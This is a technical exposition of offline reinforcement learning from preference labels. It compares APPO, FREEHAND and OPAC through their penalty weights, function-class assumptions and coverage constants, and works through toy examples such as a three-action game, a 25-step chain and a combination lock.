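$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a) - \mu(a)\big]\, d(a) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{a,b} \mu(a)\,\mu(b)\,\big|d(a) - d(b)\big|$$

Lowering one action by $\Delta$ reduces the first term by $[\pi(a) - \mu(a)]\Delta$ and adds $2\lambda\mu(a)[1-\mu(a)]\Delta$ to the penalty. The reward player therefore leaves the action at its estimate as long as

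$$\pi(a) \;\le\; \mu(a) + 2\lambda\,\mu(a)\big[1-\mu(a)\big]$$

Once the policy exceeds the limit, the reward player lowers the action's reward as far as the reward bounds allow. A policy that always takes action $a$ stays within the limit only if $\lambda$ is at least $1/(2\mu(a))$, which is 5 for B and 500 for C. A similar limit applies to B and C together, because the reward player can lower both rewards at once.

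The policy player does best by staying within all the limits. It gives C, which has the highest estimate, as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for B and gives A the rest. The table shows the solution for several weights, with ties resolved in the policy player's favour.

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.5% | 0.64 |
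| 11 | 0% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0% | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0.68 |
| 225 | 0% | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.53 |
| 600 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

With a weight of 2, the policy stops at about 46% on B, because the reward player would cut B's reward to zero if the policy went higher. With a weight of 11, B has no effective limit and C is still limited to 2.3%, so the overestimate does little harm. With a weight above 225, the policy is worse than the recorded behaviour, and from 500 upwards it always picks C.

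The reward estimate is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how rare an action can be before the game no longer relies on its estimate. The cut-off is $1/(2\lambda)$ of the recordings, or one in 22 for a weight of 11 and one in 1,200 for a weight of 600. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore amounts to assuming that the best action is at least this common in the recordings. For longer episodes, the theorem's condition is the corresponding assumption about whole trajectories.

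The data can't confirm the assertion. If C's true reward were 1 instead of 0.2 and nothing else changed, C would win two comparisons with A about 39% of the time instead of 18%. The labels could still be exactly the same as in the unlucky draw, but the right weight would be at least 500.

More labels don't change the cut-off either, because it depends only on $\lambda$ and $\mu$. With 100,000 pairs, the estimate for C is fairly accurate, but a weight of 11 still restricts C to 2.3%, even if C is the best action. FREEHAND's confidence set narrows as comparisons accumulate, so its policy would move to C once the evidence was strong enough. APPO's penalty depends on how often an action occurs in the recordings, not on how many times judges have compared it with another action.

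### How far the policy can fall below the recorded behaviour

A badly chosen weight does limited damage if the reward estimate is accurate on recorded pairs. As noted above, the exact solution of the game is at most $\lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*)$ worse than the behaviour policy, where $\mathcal E(r^*)$ is the average error of the reward estimate on those pairs. This bound is not one of Kang and Oh's results, though it uses the same comparison with the true reward as their proof. To derive it, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy player's choice in the exact game and $\hat r^{\,\text{adv}}$ the reward player's response to it. Then

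$$G(\hat\pi, r^*) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(r^*) \;\ge\; G(\hat\pi, \hat r^{\,\text{adv}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal E(\hat r^{\,\text{adv}}) \;\ge\; G(\hat\pi, \hat r^{\,\text{adv}}) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because the reward player could have chosen the true reward, and the second because the penalty is never negative. The third holds because the policy player could have chosen $\mu$, whose lead over itself is zero under every reward. Since $G(\hat\pi, r^*)$ is the learned policy's true lead over $\mu$, the bound follows.

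The bound holds for every $\lambda \ge 0$ without a coverage assumption, but it requires exact play and a reward class that contains the true reward. APPO's mixture of policies satisfies the same bound with added terms for sampling error and policy regret, because the regret bound holds against $\mu$ as well as the optimal policy.

In the example, the average error on recorded pairs is about 0.0044 because few of them include C. At a weight of 11, the bound allows a loss of 0.05, but the policy gains 0.26 over the recorded behaviour. At a weight of 600, the bound allows a loss of 2.6, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy loses 0.33.

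ATAC, the earlier game for data with recorded rewards, has a wider margin. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with $N$ recorded transitions, its policy falls below the behaviour policy by at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} \;+\; \frac{\beta\, V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N}$$

plus an optimisation error. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $d$ measures the size of the value and policy classes, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that shrinks rewards at each later step. The loss still vanishes as data accumulate if $\beta$ grows, as long as it grows more slowly than $N$. In APPO's bound, the error of the reward estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt M$, so $\lambda$ has to grow more slowly than $\sqrt M$. With 100 times as much data, the safe range for $\beta$ extends by a factor of about 100, and the range for $\lambda$ by about 10. The two weights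 multiply different quantities, so one can compare only these rates and not the values themselves.

A weight of zero is a safe starting point in both games. ATAC then ignores the recorded rewards and imitates the behaviour policy, and in the three-action game the solution is $\mu$ itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ gradually and testing each policy in the real environment. The same search would work in the example, because the true reward climbs from 0.53 to 0.79 before falling. But the search requires trials, which a purely offline learner can't run.

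ATAC's theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the behaviour policy, and experiments suggest that this assumption matters. On benchmark data sets built from human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks, ATAC failed to beat the behaviour policy even with a well-tuned $\beta$. So did every other offline algorithm in the comparison. On one data set, the behaviour policy scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their policy class could not represent the demonstrators' behaviour.

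### What the function classes must contain

Realizability means that the function class being searched contains the target function. Kang and Oh assume it for the true reward, the true dynamics, and the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. They also assume a known bound $R$ on returns and values.

The bound $R$ enters the step size $\eta$ and the constant $\kappa$. Overstating $R$ by a factor of two raises the bound on policy regret by only 25% through the step size, but can increase $\kappa$ enormously. Understating $R$ can exclude the true reward.

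The assumption on values is the most demanding, because value functions can be far more complicated than rewards. Suppose an episode has two steps and a state $x$ between 0 and 1 that doesn't change. At the second step, working earns $\theta x$ and resting earns nothing, so the reward class has one unknown number, $\theta$. If a policy works at the second step only when $x$ is above some threshold, its value at the first step, as a function of $x$, jumps at that threshold. The value class has to contain functions that jump at every possible threshold, and functions with every pattern of jumps, because other policies switch between working and resting several times as $x$ rises.

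The assumption is easy to satisfy in some cases. With 10 states and 4 actions, a value function is 40 numbers per step, and the class can include every combination. Jiang and Xie describe another case, the linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the current state and action. Every policy's value function is then linear in the same features, however complicated the policy. Nobody can verify either condition for a neural network on a robot task.

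A larger reward class makes the assumption harder to meet, since each new candidate reward adds a value function for every policy. The proof uses only the policies that APPO produces, but this doesn't help much, because APPO builds those policies from the value functions it chose in earlier rounds. Adding functions to $\mathcal F$ to fill one gap can therefore lead to new policies, whose own value functions may be missing from $\mathcal F$.

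### Completeness

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* introduces OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), an algorithm that learns rewards and values together without a transition model. Its basic version uses a numerical score for each trajectory, and an extension uses preferences. OPAC replaces APPO's assumption about the dynamics with another condition on the value class.

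Noise inflates the squared difference between a predicted value and the observed outcome. Suppose an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. Its correct value is 0.5, but the average squared difference between 0.5 and the observed outcome is 0.25. This noise depends on the value function being tested, and a function that gives both next states the same value has none. An algorithm that only minimised the squared difference would favour such functions even when they were wrong. OPAC therefore subtracts the smallest squared difference that any function in the class could achieve.

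The subtraction is accurate only if the class contains the best possible prediction. For a candidate reward $r$, value function $f$ and policy $\pi$, this prediction is

$$r_h(s,a) + \mathbb E_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big]$$

Completeness is the assumption that the class contains a good approximation to this function for every choice of policy, candidate reward and candidate value function. APPO doesn't need this assumption because it averages over next states with its transition model.

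Jiang and Xie point out that a richer function class can violate completeness more than a smaller one. In an ordinary prediction problem, by contrast, replacing a class that is too small with a richer one usually improves the fit and never worsens it. For a known reward and a single policy, the class that contains only the true value function is complete, because the formula above gives the same function back. Adding a second function usually breaks completeness, because the formula turns it into a third function that the class lacks.

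Without completeness, a common method called fitted Q-evaluation can fail even if the function class contains the right answer and the data are unlimited, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996. The method repeatedly refits the value function to the observed reward plus the discounted previous estimate of the next state's value. In a standard example, all rewards are zero, the first of two states leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. The class contains functions with the value $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second, so the correct answer is $w = 0$. If both states are equally common in the data and the discount factor is 0.95, each refit multiplies $w$ by 1.14. Starting from 1, $w$ reaches about 700 after 50 rounds. APPO avoids this failure because it solves one minimisation problem in each round instead of refitting to its own previous estimates.

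Jiang and Xie describe ways to weaken or satisfy the condition. Their pessimistic method for data with recorded rewards needs completeness only for the policy one hopes to match, and realizability for the rest. They also show how to construct a nearly complete class for a given policy, starting with a set of candidate models that includes the true environment. Each step applies the formula under each model to every function in the class and adds the results to the class. After a number of steps proportional to the length of an episode, the class is approximately complete and only moderately larger. The difficulty then lies in the set of models, as it does under APPO's assumption on transitions.

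### When the true reward is missing

Suppose the three actions A, B and C are giving zero, one and two units of a drug. One unit helps and two units do harm, so the true rewards are still 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The user assumes that each extra unit changes the reward by the same amount, so the reward class contains only straight lines and excludes the true reward.

Nearly all the informative comparisons are between no drug and one unit, so even with unlimited labels and exact optimisation, the most likely slope is about 0.28 per unit, close to the true gain of 0.3 from the first unit. Extrapolating that slope to two units ranks that dose highest. The average error on recorded pairs is only 0.005, but more labels would not eliminate it.

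A weight of 11 satisfies the theorem's condition, since $C_{TR}$ is still 10. Earlier this weight restricted C to 2.3%, but now the policy always picks C. The reward player must choose from the same class, so it can lower the reward for two units only by reducing the slope, which contradicts the many comparisons between no drug and one unit. Reducing the slope by $\Delta$ lowers the policy's lead by $1.90\Delta$ but adds $2.02\Delta$ to the penalty, so the reward player keeps the estimate.

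The result is a true reward of 0.2, which is 0.33 below that of the recorded behaviour. The safety bound would have allowed a loss of at most 0.06. The bound fails because its first step requires that the reward player can choose the true reward. Leaving the true reward out of the function class therefore weakens the reward player as well as the reward estimate.

If the user added a squared term, the class would contain the true reward, because a parabola can pass through any three points. The algorithm would then choose B if it had unlimited labels. With only a thousand pairs, its estimate for C would again be unreliable, and the result would depend on the penalty weight.

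Kang and Oh's theorem has no error term for a class that only approximately contains the truth. OPAC's theorem has such terms for its value class. With $\varepsilon$ as the mean squared misfit in both realizability and completeness, they add up to a constant times

$$2\sqrt{H\,C_{sa}\,\varepsilon} + H\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $C_{sa}$ is the state-action coverage constant, the largest ratio of the probabilities of a state and action at one step under the optimal policy and under $\mu$. With ten steps, a constant of 10 and a typical misfit of 0.01 (so $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001), this comes to 0.3, compared with a largest possible return of 10. These terms don't shrink with more data. But OPAC's theorem still assumes that the reward class contains the true reward exactly.

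The drug example suggests why it is hard to add an error term for rewards. The closest available reward function can be slightly wrong on the recordings but very wrong on the policy the algorithm chooses, and coverage of the optimal policy does not limit that error. Cheng and colleagues deal with a similar problem for value functions by requiring the misfit to be small on the states and actions that any policy in the class would visit. A comparable condition for rewards would rule out the straight line, which is off by almost 0.9 on the difference between two units and no drug.

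### Choosing the settings from the data

In ordinary prediction problems, users can choose such settings with held-out data. A classifier's error rate on 1,000 fresh examples is within about 0.04 of its true value with 95% confidence, whatever method produced the classifier. A policy is harder to check because the data were recorded under $\mu$ rather than under the policy being checked.

Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each recorded return by the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the new policy and under $\mu$. The estimate is unbiased, but the weights can be huge. An estimate for "always C" would use only the recordings of C, each with a weight of 1,000, and 1,000 pairs contain about two such recordings. Jiang and Xie show that the weights can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If $\mu$ chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, only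 about one trajectory in a million matches a given sequence of actions.

Preference data add a further difficulty because they contain no recorded returns to weight. Using the reward estimate in their place would repeat the algorithm's error, since that estimate gives "always C" a perfect score. If a second estimate were fitted to 1,000 newly labeled pairs, C would again appear in only about two of them, so the same bad luck could easily recur. Held-out labels wouldn't reveal the mistake in the drug example either, because the straight line predicts that one unit beats no drug 57.0% of the time and the true figure is 57.4%.

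Cheng and colleagues described choosing such settings from offline data as a difficult open question in 2022, and Jiang and Xie still called model selection highly challenging in 2025. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each data set by testing the resulting policies online.

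## Which behaviour the dataset must contain

APPO's guarantee also depends on the trajectory coverage constant $C_{TR}$, which is usually very large in long episodes. Zhan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that preference-based learning requires trajectory coverage. Later work suggests an exception when the data comes from a single policy that chooses actions based only on the current state.

### Three measures of coverage

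The state-action coverage constant compares two policies one step at a time. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the constant is

$$C_{sa} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

The trajectory coverage constant compares whole episodes, where $d^\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$:

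$$C_{TR} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)}$$

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) why $C_{sa}$ is never the larger of the two. The probability of passing through a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio between their corresponding terms.

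$C_{TR}$ can be far larger than $C_{sa}$. Suppose an episode has 25 steps, the state never changes, and the only actions are left and right. The behaviour policy $\mu$ picks each action with probability 1/2, while the optimal policy always goes left. At each step, the optimal action is twice as likely under the optimal policy as under $\mu$, so $C_{sa}$ is 2. The optimal trajectory has probability 1 under the optimal policy and $2^{-25}$ under $\mu$, so $C_{TR}$ is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. A million recorded episodes would include about 500,000 left actions at every step, but would have only about a 3% chance of including the optimal trajectory.

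The gap exists because many trajectories pass through the same state. If the state were the full list of actions so far, only one trajectory would lead to each final state, and $C_{sa}$ would also be 34 million. Jia and colleagues note that this is essentially the case for language models that generate text token by token.

FREEHAND uses a coefficient $C_r$ that depends on the reward class as well as the recordings. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $e_r(\tau) = r^*(\tau) - r(\tau)$ be its error on a trajectory. With $\mu$ as the reference and a target policy $\pi$, the coefficient is

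$$C_r = \max_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb E_{\pi}[e_r(\tau)] - \mathbb E_{\mu}[e_r(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1 \sim \mu}\big[(e_r(\tau^0) - e_r(\tau^1))^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the error in the target policy's lead over $\mu$, and the denominator is the typical error on a recorded pair. Rare behaviour does no harm if every candidate that is accurate on the recordings is also accurate on that behaviour.

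The coefficient has a simple upper bound when the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(\tau)$. Let $x$ be the difference between the average features of the target policy and those of $\mu$, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(\tau^0) - \phi(\tau^1))(\phi(\tau^0) - \phi(\tau^1))^\top$ over the recorded pairs. Then $C_r$ is at most

$$C_{\text{lin}} = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$$

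This is large when the target policy differs from $\mu$ in a direction in which the recorded pairs hardly vary.

If going left has a separate unknown value at each step of the 25-step example, there are 25 features. Every entry of $x$ is then 0.5, and $\Sigma$ has 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $C_{\text{lin}}$ is $\sqrt{12.5}$, or about 3.5. If the reward could instead be any function of the whole trajectory, $C_r$ would be about 4,100. FREEHAND's label requirement is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so the table compares squared coefficients.

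| Measure in the 25-step example | Value |
|---|---|
| $C_{sa}$ | 2 |
| $C_{TR}$ | 34 million |
| $C_r^2$, rewards that add up over steps | 12.5 |
| $C_r^2$, any reward on whole trajectories | 17 million |

### The case for trajectory coverage

Zhan and colleagues support their conclusion with two lower bounds. Each is a minimum loss that any algorithm will have on at least one problem of a given type.

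One of them covers problems in which $C_{TR}$ is at most $C$. With $N$ labelled pairs, the worst-case expected loss is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{N}}\right\}$$

A loss below $\epsilon$ therefore requires a number of labels proportional to $(C-1)/\epsilon^2$, and FREEHAND nearly matches this. But the proof doesn't separate the two coverage constants. For $C$ of at least 2, the recordings in the proof contain only two trajectories, "always left" with probability $1/C$ and "always right" otherwise. Going left then has probability $1/C$ both at each step and over the whole episode, so $C_{sa}$ and $C_{TR}$ are equal. The theorem shows that poor coverage increases the number of labels needed, whichever constant one uses to measure it.

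The other lower bound does distinguish the two kinds of coverage. It applies to episodes of two or more steps, with rewards that add up over the steps and $C_{sa}$ at most $C$. The worst-case expected loss is at least a constant times $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, no matter how many labels there are. Zhan and colleagues infer that state-action coverage can't replace trajectory coverage without additional assumptions, for example about the structure of the reward. Kang and Oh draw the same conclusion when they assume trajectory coverage for APPO.

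A two-step version with $C = 2$ shows how the proof works. The reward function either gives 1 for each step left and nothing for each step right, or the reverse.

| Actions | Share of recordings | Return if left earns 1 | Return if right earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the recordings at each step, so $C_{sa}$ is 2 under either reward function. But both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 under both functions, so every label is equally likely to go either way. The learner can't tell whether left or right is better. Whatever policy it chooses, its losses under the two reward functions add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

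### The assumption that changes the result

In Zhan and colleagues' setting, the two sides of a pair can come from different distributions. Their theorem puts the coverage condition on one distribution and fixes the other separately. The proof uses the same distribution for both sides, so this separate treatment does not explain the result.

It matters that the two actions in a recording are always opposites. The state never changes, so a policy that reacts only to the current state would choose the two actions independently. If it went left half the time at each step, it would produce all four sequences equally often, and five in eight random pairs of these sequences would help to identify the better action. For example, "left, left" would win against "right, right" 88% of the time if left were better and 12% if right were better.

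The recordings in the proof must therefore have come from another source, such as an operator who remembers the previous action and always switches, or two operators with opposite fixed habits whose recordings were pooled. Zhan and colleagues allow such data because they accept any distribution over trajectories. Jia and colleagues assume that the data came from a single Markov policy, meaning one whose choices depend only on the current state. Comparing the proofs suggests that this assumption, not a special reward structure, makes state-action coverage enough.

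### Why errors cannot cancel in Markov data

Jia and colleagues compare process supervision, where the data include a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where they include only a total for each trajectory. Errors on individual steps can cancel in a total and so stay hidden. In the two-step example, a reward estimate that confuses left and right is wrong by 1 at each step, but the errors have opposite signs in every recording, whereas on "left, left" they have the same sign and add up to 2.

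The main tool of Jia and colleagues is a lemma that limits such cancellation. For any function $f$ of a state and an action, let $f(\tau)$ be its sum along a trajectory. If $\mu$ is Markov, then

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\le\; c\,H^3\,C_{sa}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

where $c$ is a constant and $C_{sa}$ is the state-action constant for $\pi$. To apply the lemma, one takes $f$ to be the error of a reward estimate.

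The proof relies on earlier and later events being independent once the current state is known. Suppose the total error is small on nearly all recordings. If the errors before some common state varied a lot, the errors after it would have to offset them, which independence makes impossible. The error up to each common state must therefore be nearly the same on every recording that passes through it, and so must the error afterwards. A policy that mostly visits common states can't build up a large total error either.

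The constant $c$ in the published proof is 7,425, which matters for episodes of moderate length. In the 25-step example, the factor in the lemma is 232 million, which is larger than $C_{TR}$. With the same coin-flipping policy, the factor is smaller than $C_{TR}$ only for episodes of 29 steps or more.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* uses a sharper 2025 inequality by Yuan and colleagues. It bounds the square of the average error instead of the average squared error, with a factor of only $H C_{sa}$, which is 50 in the example.

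A version of this inequality for return differences has a short proof. Let $e(\tau)$ be the total error of a candidate reward. Let $A_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ changes the expected total error, compared with the average action of $\mu$, if $\mu$ makes all later choices. As a recorded trajectory unfolds, its expected total error shifts by $A_h(s_h,a_h)$ with each action and by some random amount with each change of state. These shifts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

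$$\operatorname{Var}_\mu\big(e(\tau)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb E_\mu\big[A_h(s_h,a_h)^2\big]$$

By the performance difference lemma, the error in the lead of $\pi$ over $\mu$ is the sum of the averages of $A_h$ under $\pi$. Since $A_h$ depends only on the current state and action, its mean square under $\pi$ is at most $C_{sa}$ times its mean square under $\mu$. Combining the $H$ steps with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

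$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[e(\tau)] - \mathbb E_\mu[e(\tau)]\big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C_{sa}\,\operatorname{Var}_\mu\big(e(\tau)\big)$$

If $\mu$ depended directly on earlier actions, $A_h$ would too, and a bound on state-action ratios would no longer be enough. The proof fails at this step for the two-step example.

### What this means for FREEHAND and APPO

The mean squared error on a pair of recordings is twice the variance of $e(\tau)$, so the inequality implies that

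$$C_r^2 \;\le\; \frac{H\,C_{sa}}{2}$$

when the rewards add up over steps and the behaviour policy is Markov. In the 25-step example this bound is 25, compared with an actual value of 12.5. FREEHAND's existing theorem therefore already gives a guarantee that depends on state-action coverage in this setting, without any change to the algorithm. If the dynamics are unknown, the theorem has a further term, but that term also requires only state-action coverage.

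A similar change seems possible for APPO, although Kang and Oh don't make it. Their proof uses trajectory coverage to limit the disagreement between the reward estimate $\hat r$ and the reward player's choice $r^t$ about the optimal policy. For Markov data, the argument above also works with absolute values, because the average size of each shift is at most twice the average distance of the total from its mean. This gives

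$$G(\pi^*, \hat r) - G(\pi^*, r^t) \;\le\; 2H\,C_{sa}\,\mathcal E(r^t)$$

A penalty weight of $2HC_{sa}$ would then be enough. In the 25-step example, the weight would be 100 instead of 34 million. The user would still have to choose it without knowing $C_{sa}$, but an error in guessing the recorded behaviour would no longer multiply over the steps.

Real recordings may not be Markov, because data sets often pool the work of several operators, and an operator may react to something that the recorded state leaves out. APPO's own output would also produce unsuitable recordings, since it picks one of $T$ policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Pooling does limited damage if one of the contributing policies is Markov and covers the optimal policy by itself. The variance of the pooled errors is then at least that policy's share of the recordings times the variance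 of its own errors, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly the inverse of that share. In the two-step example, neither operator alone covers the optimal policy.

### A guarantee for preferences with state-action coverage

Jia and colleagues extend their result to preferences, but for a method that simply maximises the estimated reward. With $n$ labelled pairs and returns between 0 and $V_{\max}$, their bound on the loss is proportional to

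$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\max\{C_{sa}(\pi^*),\, C_{sa}(\hat\pi)\}}{n}}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The recordings must therefore cover the learned policy as well as the optimal one, and nobody knows in advance which policy the method will choose. In the three-action example, plain maximisation picks C after the unlucky draw, and the constant for C is 1,000.

OPAC removes the dependence on $\hat\pi$ by adding pessimism. In round $k$, given the current policy $\pi^k$, it chooses a value function $f$ and a per-step reward function $r$ together, to minimise

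$$\sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi^k) - f_h(s_h,a_h)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{BE}}(\pi^k, r, f) + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r)$$

The sum is the same as in APPO and favours value functions that make the current policy look worse than the recorded actions. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{BE}}$ measures how inconsistent $f$ is with $r$ and the recorded transitions, after the noise correction described earlier. $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. OPAC then updates the policy with exponential weights, as APPO does, and returns a mixture of all the policies.

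Kang and Oh rejected a likelihood penalty of this kind for APPO because small departures from a correct estimate always improve the penalised objective. A larger $\beta$ makes those departures smaller, so the user can reduce their effect by raising $\beta$ as the data set grows.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that, for suitable settings and at least $n$ rounds, OPAC's loss is at most of order

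$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that describe the preference model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so returns can be as large as $H$. Besides the assumptions on the function classes described earlier, the theorem requires coverage of the optimal policy only.

Reducing the loss to $\epsilon$ takes a number of pairs proportional to $H^4 C_{sa}/\epsilon^2$. In the 25-step example, this expression is 125,000 for a loss of 2.5, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. That figure leaves out the constants, so it is not an estimate of the data needed. But where this expression has $C_{sa}$, APPO's theorem has $C_{TR}^2$, which is about $10^{15}$ here.

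A matching lower bound shows that the $H^2$ is unavoidable with numerical scores. It uses a deterministic chain with one state per step and two actions, where $C_{sa}$ is at most 2 and there is nothing to learn about the dynamics. Even so, no algorithm that sees only one noisy total score per trajectory can guarantee an expected loss smaller than order $H^2/\sqrt n$. An expected loss of $\epsilon$ therefore requires order $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, a factor of $H$ more than the corresponding lower bound of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ for data with a reward at every step.

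For preferences, the constants that describe the preference model can matter far more than this factor. The theorem treats them as fixed, but they depend on the range of possible returns. With a logistic link function and returns up to 25, $\kappa$ is about 70 billion, far more than $C_{TR}$ in the example. Jia and colleagues' bound has the same problem because it contains the factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$, and they regard exponential dependence on the range of returns as a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. State-action coverage therefore avoids exponential growth with episode length only if the range of returns doesn't grow too.

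### When every step has to succeed

All these results assume that the return is a sum of rewards. Many tasks have a single outcome that depends on every step. A mathematical proof is valid only if each line is, and an assembled machine may work only if each part is in place. If the reward is 1 for a successful step and 0 for a failed one, the return in such tasks is the product of the rewards.

OPAC's authors prove that this case can require exponentially many recordings, even with deterministic dynamics and $C_{sa}$ at most 2. With $n$ trajectories and a success-or-failure label for each, the worst-case expected loss of any algorithm is at least

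$$\frac14\left(1 - n\cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

An expected loss below 1/8 requires at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or about 8.4 million for 25 steps.

A combination lock shows the difficulty. Its dial turns left or right at each of 25 steps, and it opens only if every turn is correct. If coin flips chose the turns in the recorded attempts, only about one attempt in 34 million would open the lock. A failed attempt with 24 correct turns has the same result as one with none.

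The theorem covers outcome labels, but using preferences instead wouldn't reduce the number of attempts needed here. Knowing whether each of two attempts succeeded is enough to generate the preference label for the pair, so $n$ comparisons contain no more information than $2n$ outcomes. At least 4.2 million pairs would still be necessary.

The reward becomes a sum again if we define the state as the full list of turns so far and give the entire reward at the last step. The earlier results apply again, but $C_{sa}$ rises from 2 to 34 million. A small state-action constant is therefore reassuring only if the reward is also a sum over steps under the same definition of the state.

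Some other ways of combining rewards remain manageable. The extended version of OPAC requires the combining rule to be known, and its bound includes a coefficient that compares differences in per-step rewards with the resulting differences in outcomes. For two combinations of the lock that differ in one turn, this ratio is already 17 million. The coefficient is small only if changing the reward of a single step visibly changes the outcomes of typical recordings.

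### Whether the data can reveal their own coverage

Calculating any of these constants for the optimal policy requires knowing that policy. For general reward classes, $C_r$ also depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

The linear coefficient $C_{\text{lin}}$ is more useful. Its matrix $\Sigma$ comes directly from the recorded pairs and doesn't require labels, so a user who knows the dynamics can calculate the coefficient for any specified policy.

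In the three-action example, each action is its own feature. With the expected mix of pairs, the coefficient is 0.24 for "always A", 2.1 for "always B" and 22 for "always C". The number of labels needed is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so matching "always C" would take about 110 times as many labels as matching "always B". If C is never compared with another action, its coefficient is infinite.

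The user can tell from these figures which policies the data can support, but not which one is best. No comparable formula exists when the reward model is a neural network, because the network's features change during training.

An algorithm doesn't always need the constant, however. FREEHAND's slack doesn't depend on any measure of coverage. OPAC needs a weight, but its penalty grows roughly with the square of an error, so setting the weight too low should loosen the guarantee gradually. Balancing the terms in such a bound typically gives a loss proportional to $\sqrt{C_{sa}}$ if the user knows the constant, and to $C_{sa}$ if $\beta$ depends only on the amount of data. APPO's theorem doesn't guarantee near-optimality if the weight is below the threshold.

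### What new comparisons can add

A user who can ask judges for a few more comparisons can choose pairs that random sampling rarely produces. In the three-action example, suppose the user requests 20 more comparisons between C and A after C's two lucky wins. Random sampling would need about 10,000 pairs to provide as many. With those 20 added, plain maximisation would still pick C about 18% of the time. With 100 instead, which would take 50,000 random pairs, it would pick C well under 1% of the time.

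These comparisons require no new behaviour, because judges can look again at existing recordings of C. They would help FREEHAND more than APPO, because APPO's penalty would still limit C according to C's share of the recordings.

In the two-step example, more labels on the existing recordings cannot show which action is better, since both trajectories have the same return under either reward function. The user has to produce a new trajectory. If "left, left" is compared with one of the recordings, it is preferred 73% of the time if left is better and 27% if right is better. The majority of 25 independent judgements would identify the better action more than 99% of the time. One new episode would therefore be enough, but the learning would no longer be strictly offline.

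Another option is to use good demonstrations. If the reference is a skilled operator's behaviour, FREEHAND should do about as well as that operator. If the operator's average reward has to be estimated from $N$ recordings, this adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The user still needs informative comparisons to do better than the operator.

Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same recorded state. The user can choose which actions to show, including ones that $\mu$ never took, so the recordings only have to cover the states that the optimal policy visits. If both actions are chosen at random from $|\mathcal A|$ options, the coverage coefficient is at most $|\mathcal A|$ times the largest ratio of state probabilities. In the 25-step example, this bound is 2. When the best action in each state beats all others by a fixed margin, the number of labels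 needed grows like $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

The difficulty moves to the judges, whose preferences must depend on the total reward that would follow each action if every later choice were optimal. To compare two actions, a judge must therefore foresee the best way to continue after each one, whereas comparing two completed recordings only requires assessing what happened.

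## What preference labels are assumed to mean, and what happens when they are wrong

Good coverage helps only if the labels mean what the algorithm assumes they mean. Kang and Oh's guarantee for APPO assumes that the link function is known, that returns are sums of per-step rewards, and that the labelled pairs are drawn independently. It also assumes that the same reward function underlies all the labels, whichever judge gave them.

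Assuming that a judge scores an attempt by summing rewards over its steps rules out a judge who marks it down for its worst moment. FREEHAND, by Zhan and colleagues, can accommodate such a judge because it allows any reward on a whole trajectory, but a more general reward class needs more labels. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that if judges only look at whether every step succeeded, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with episode length.

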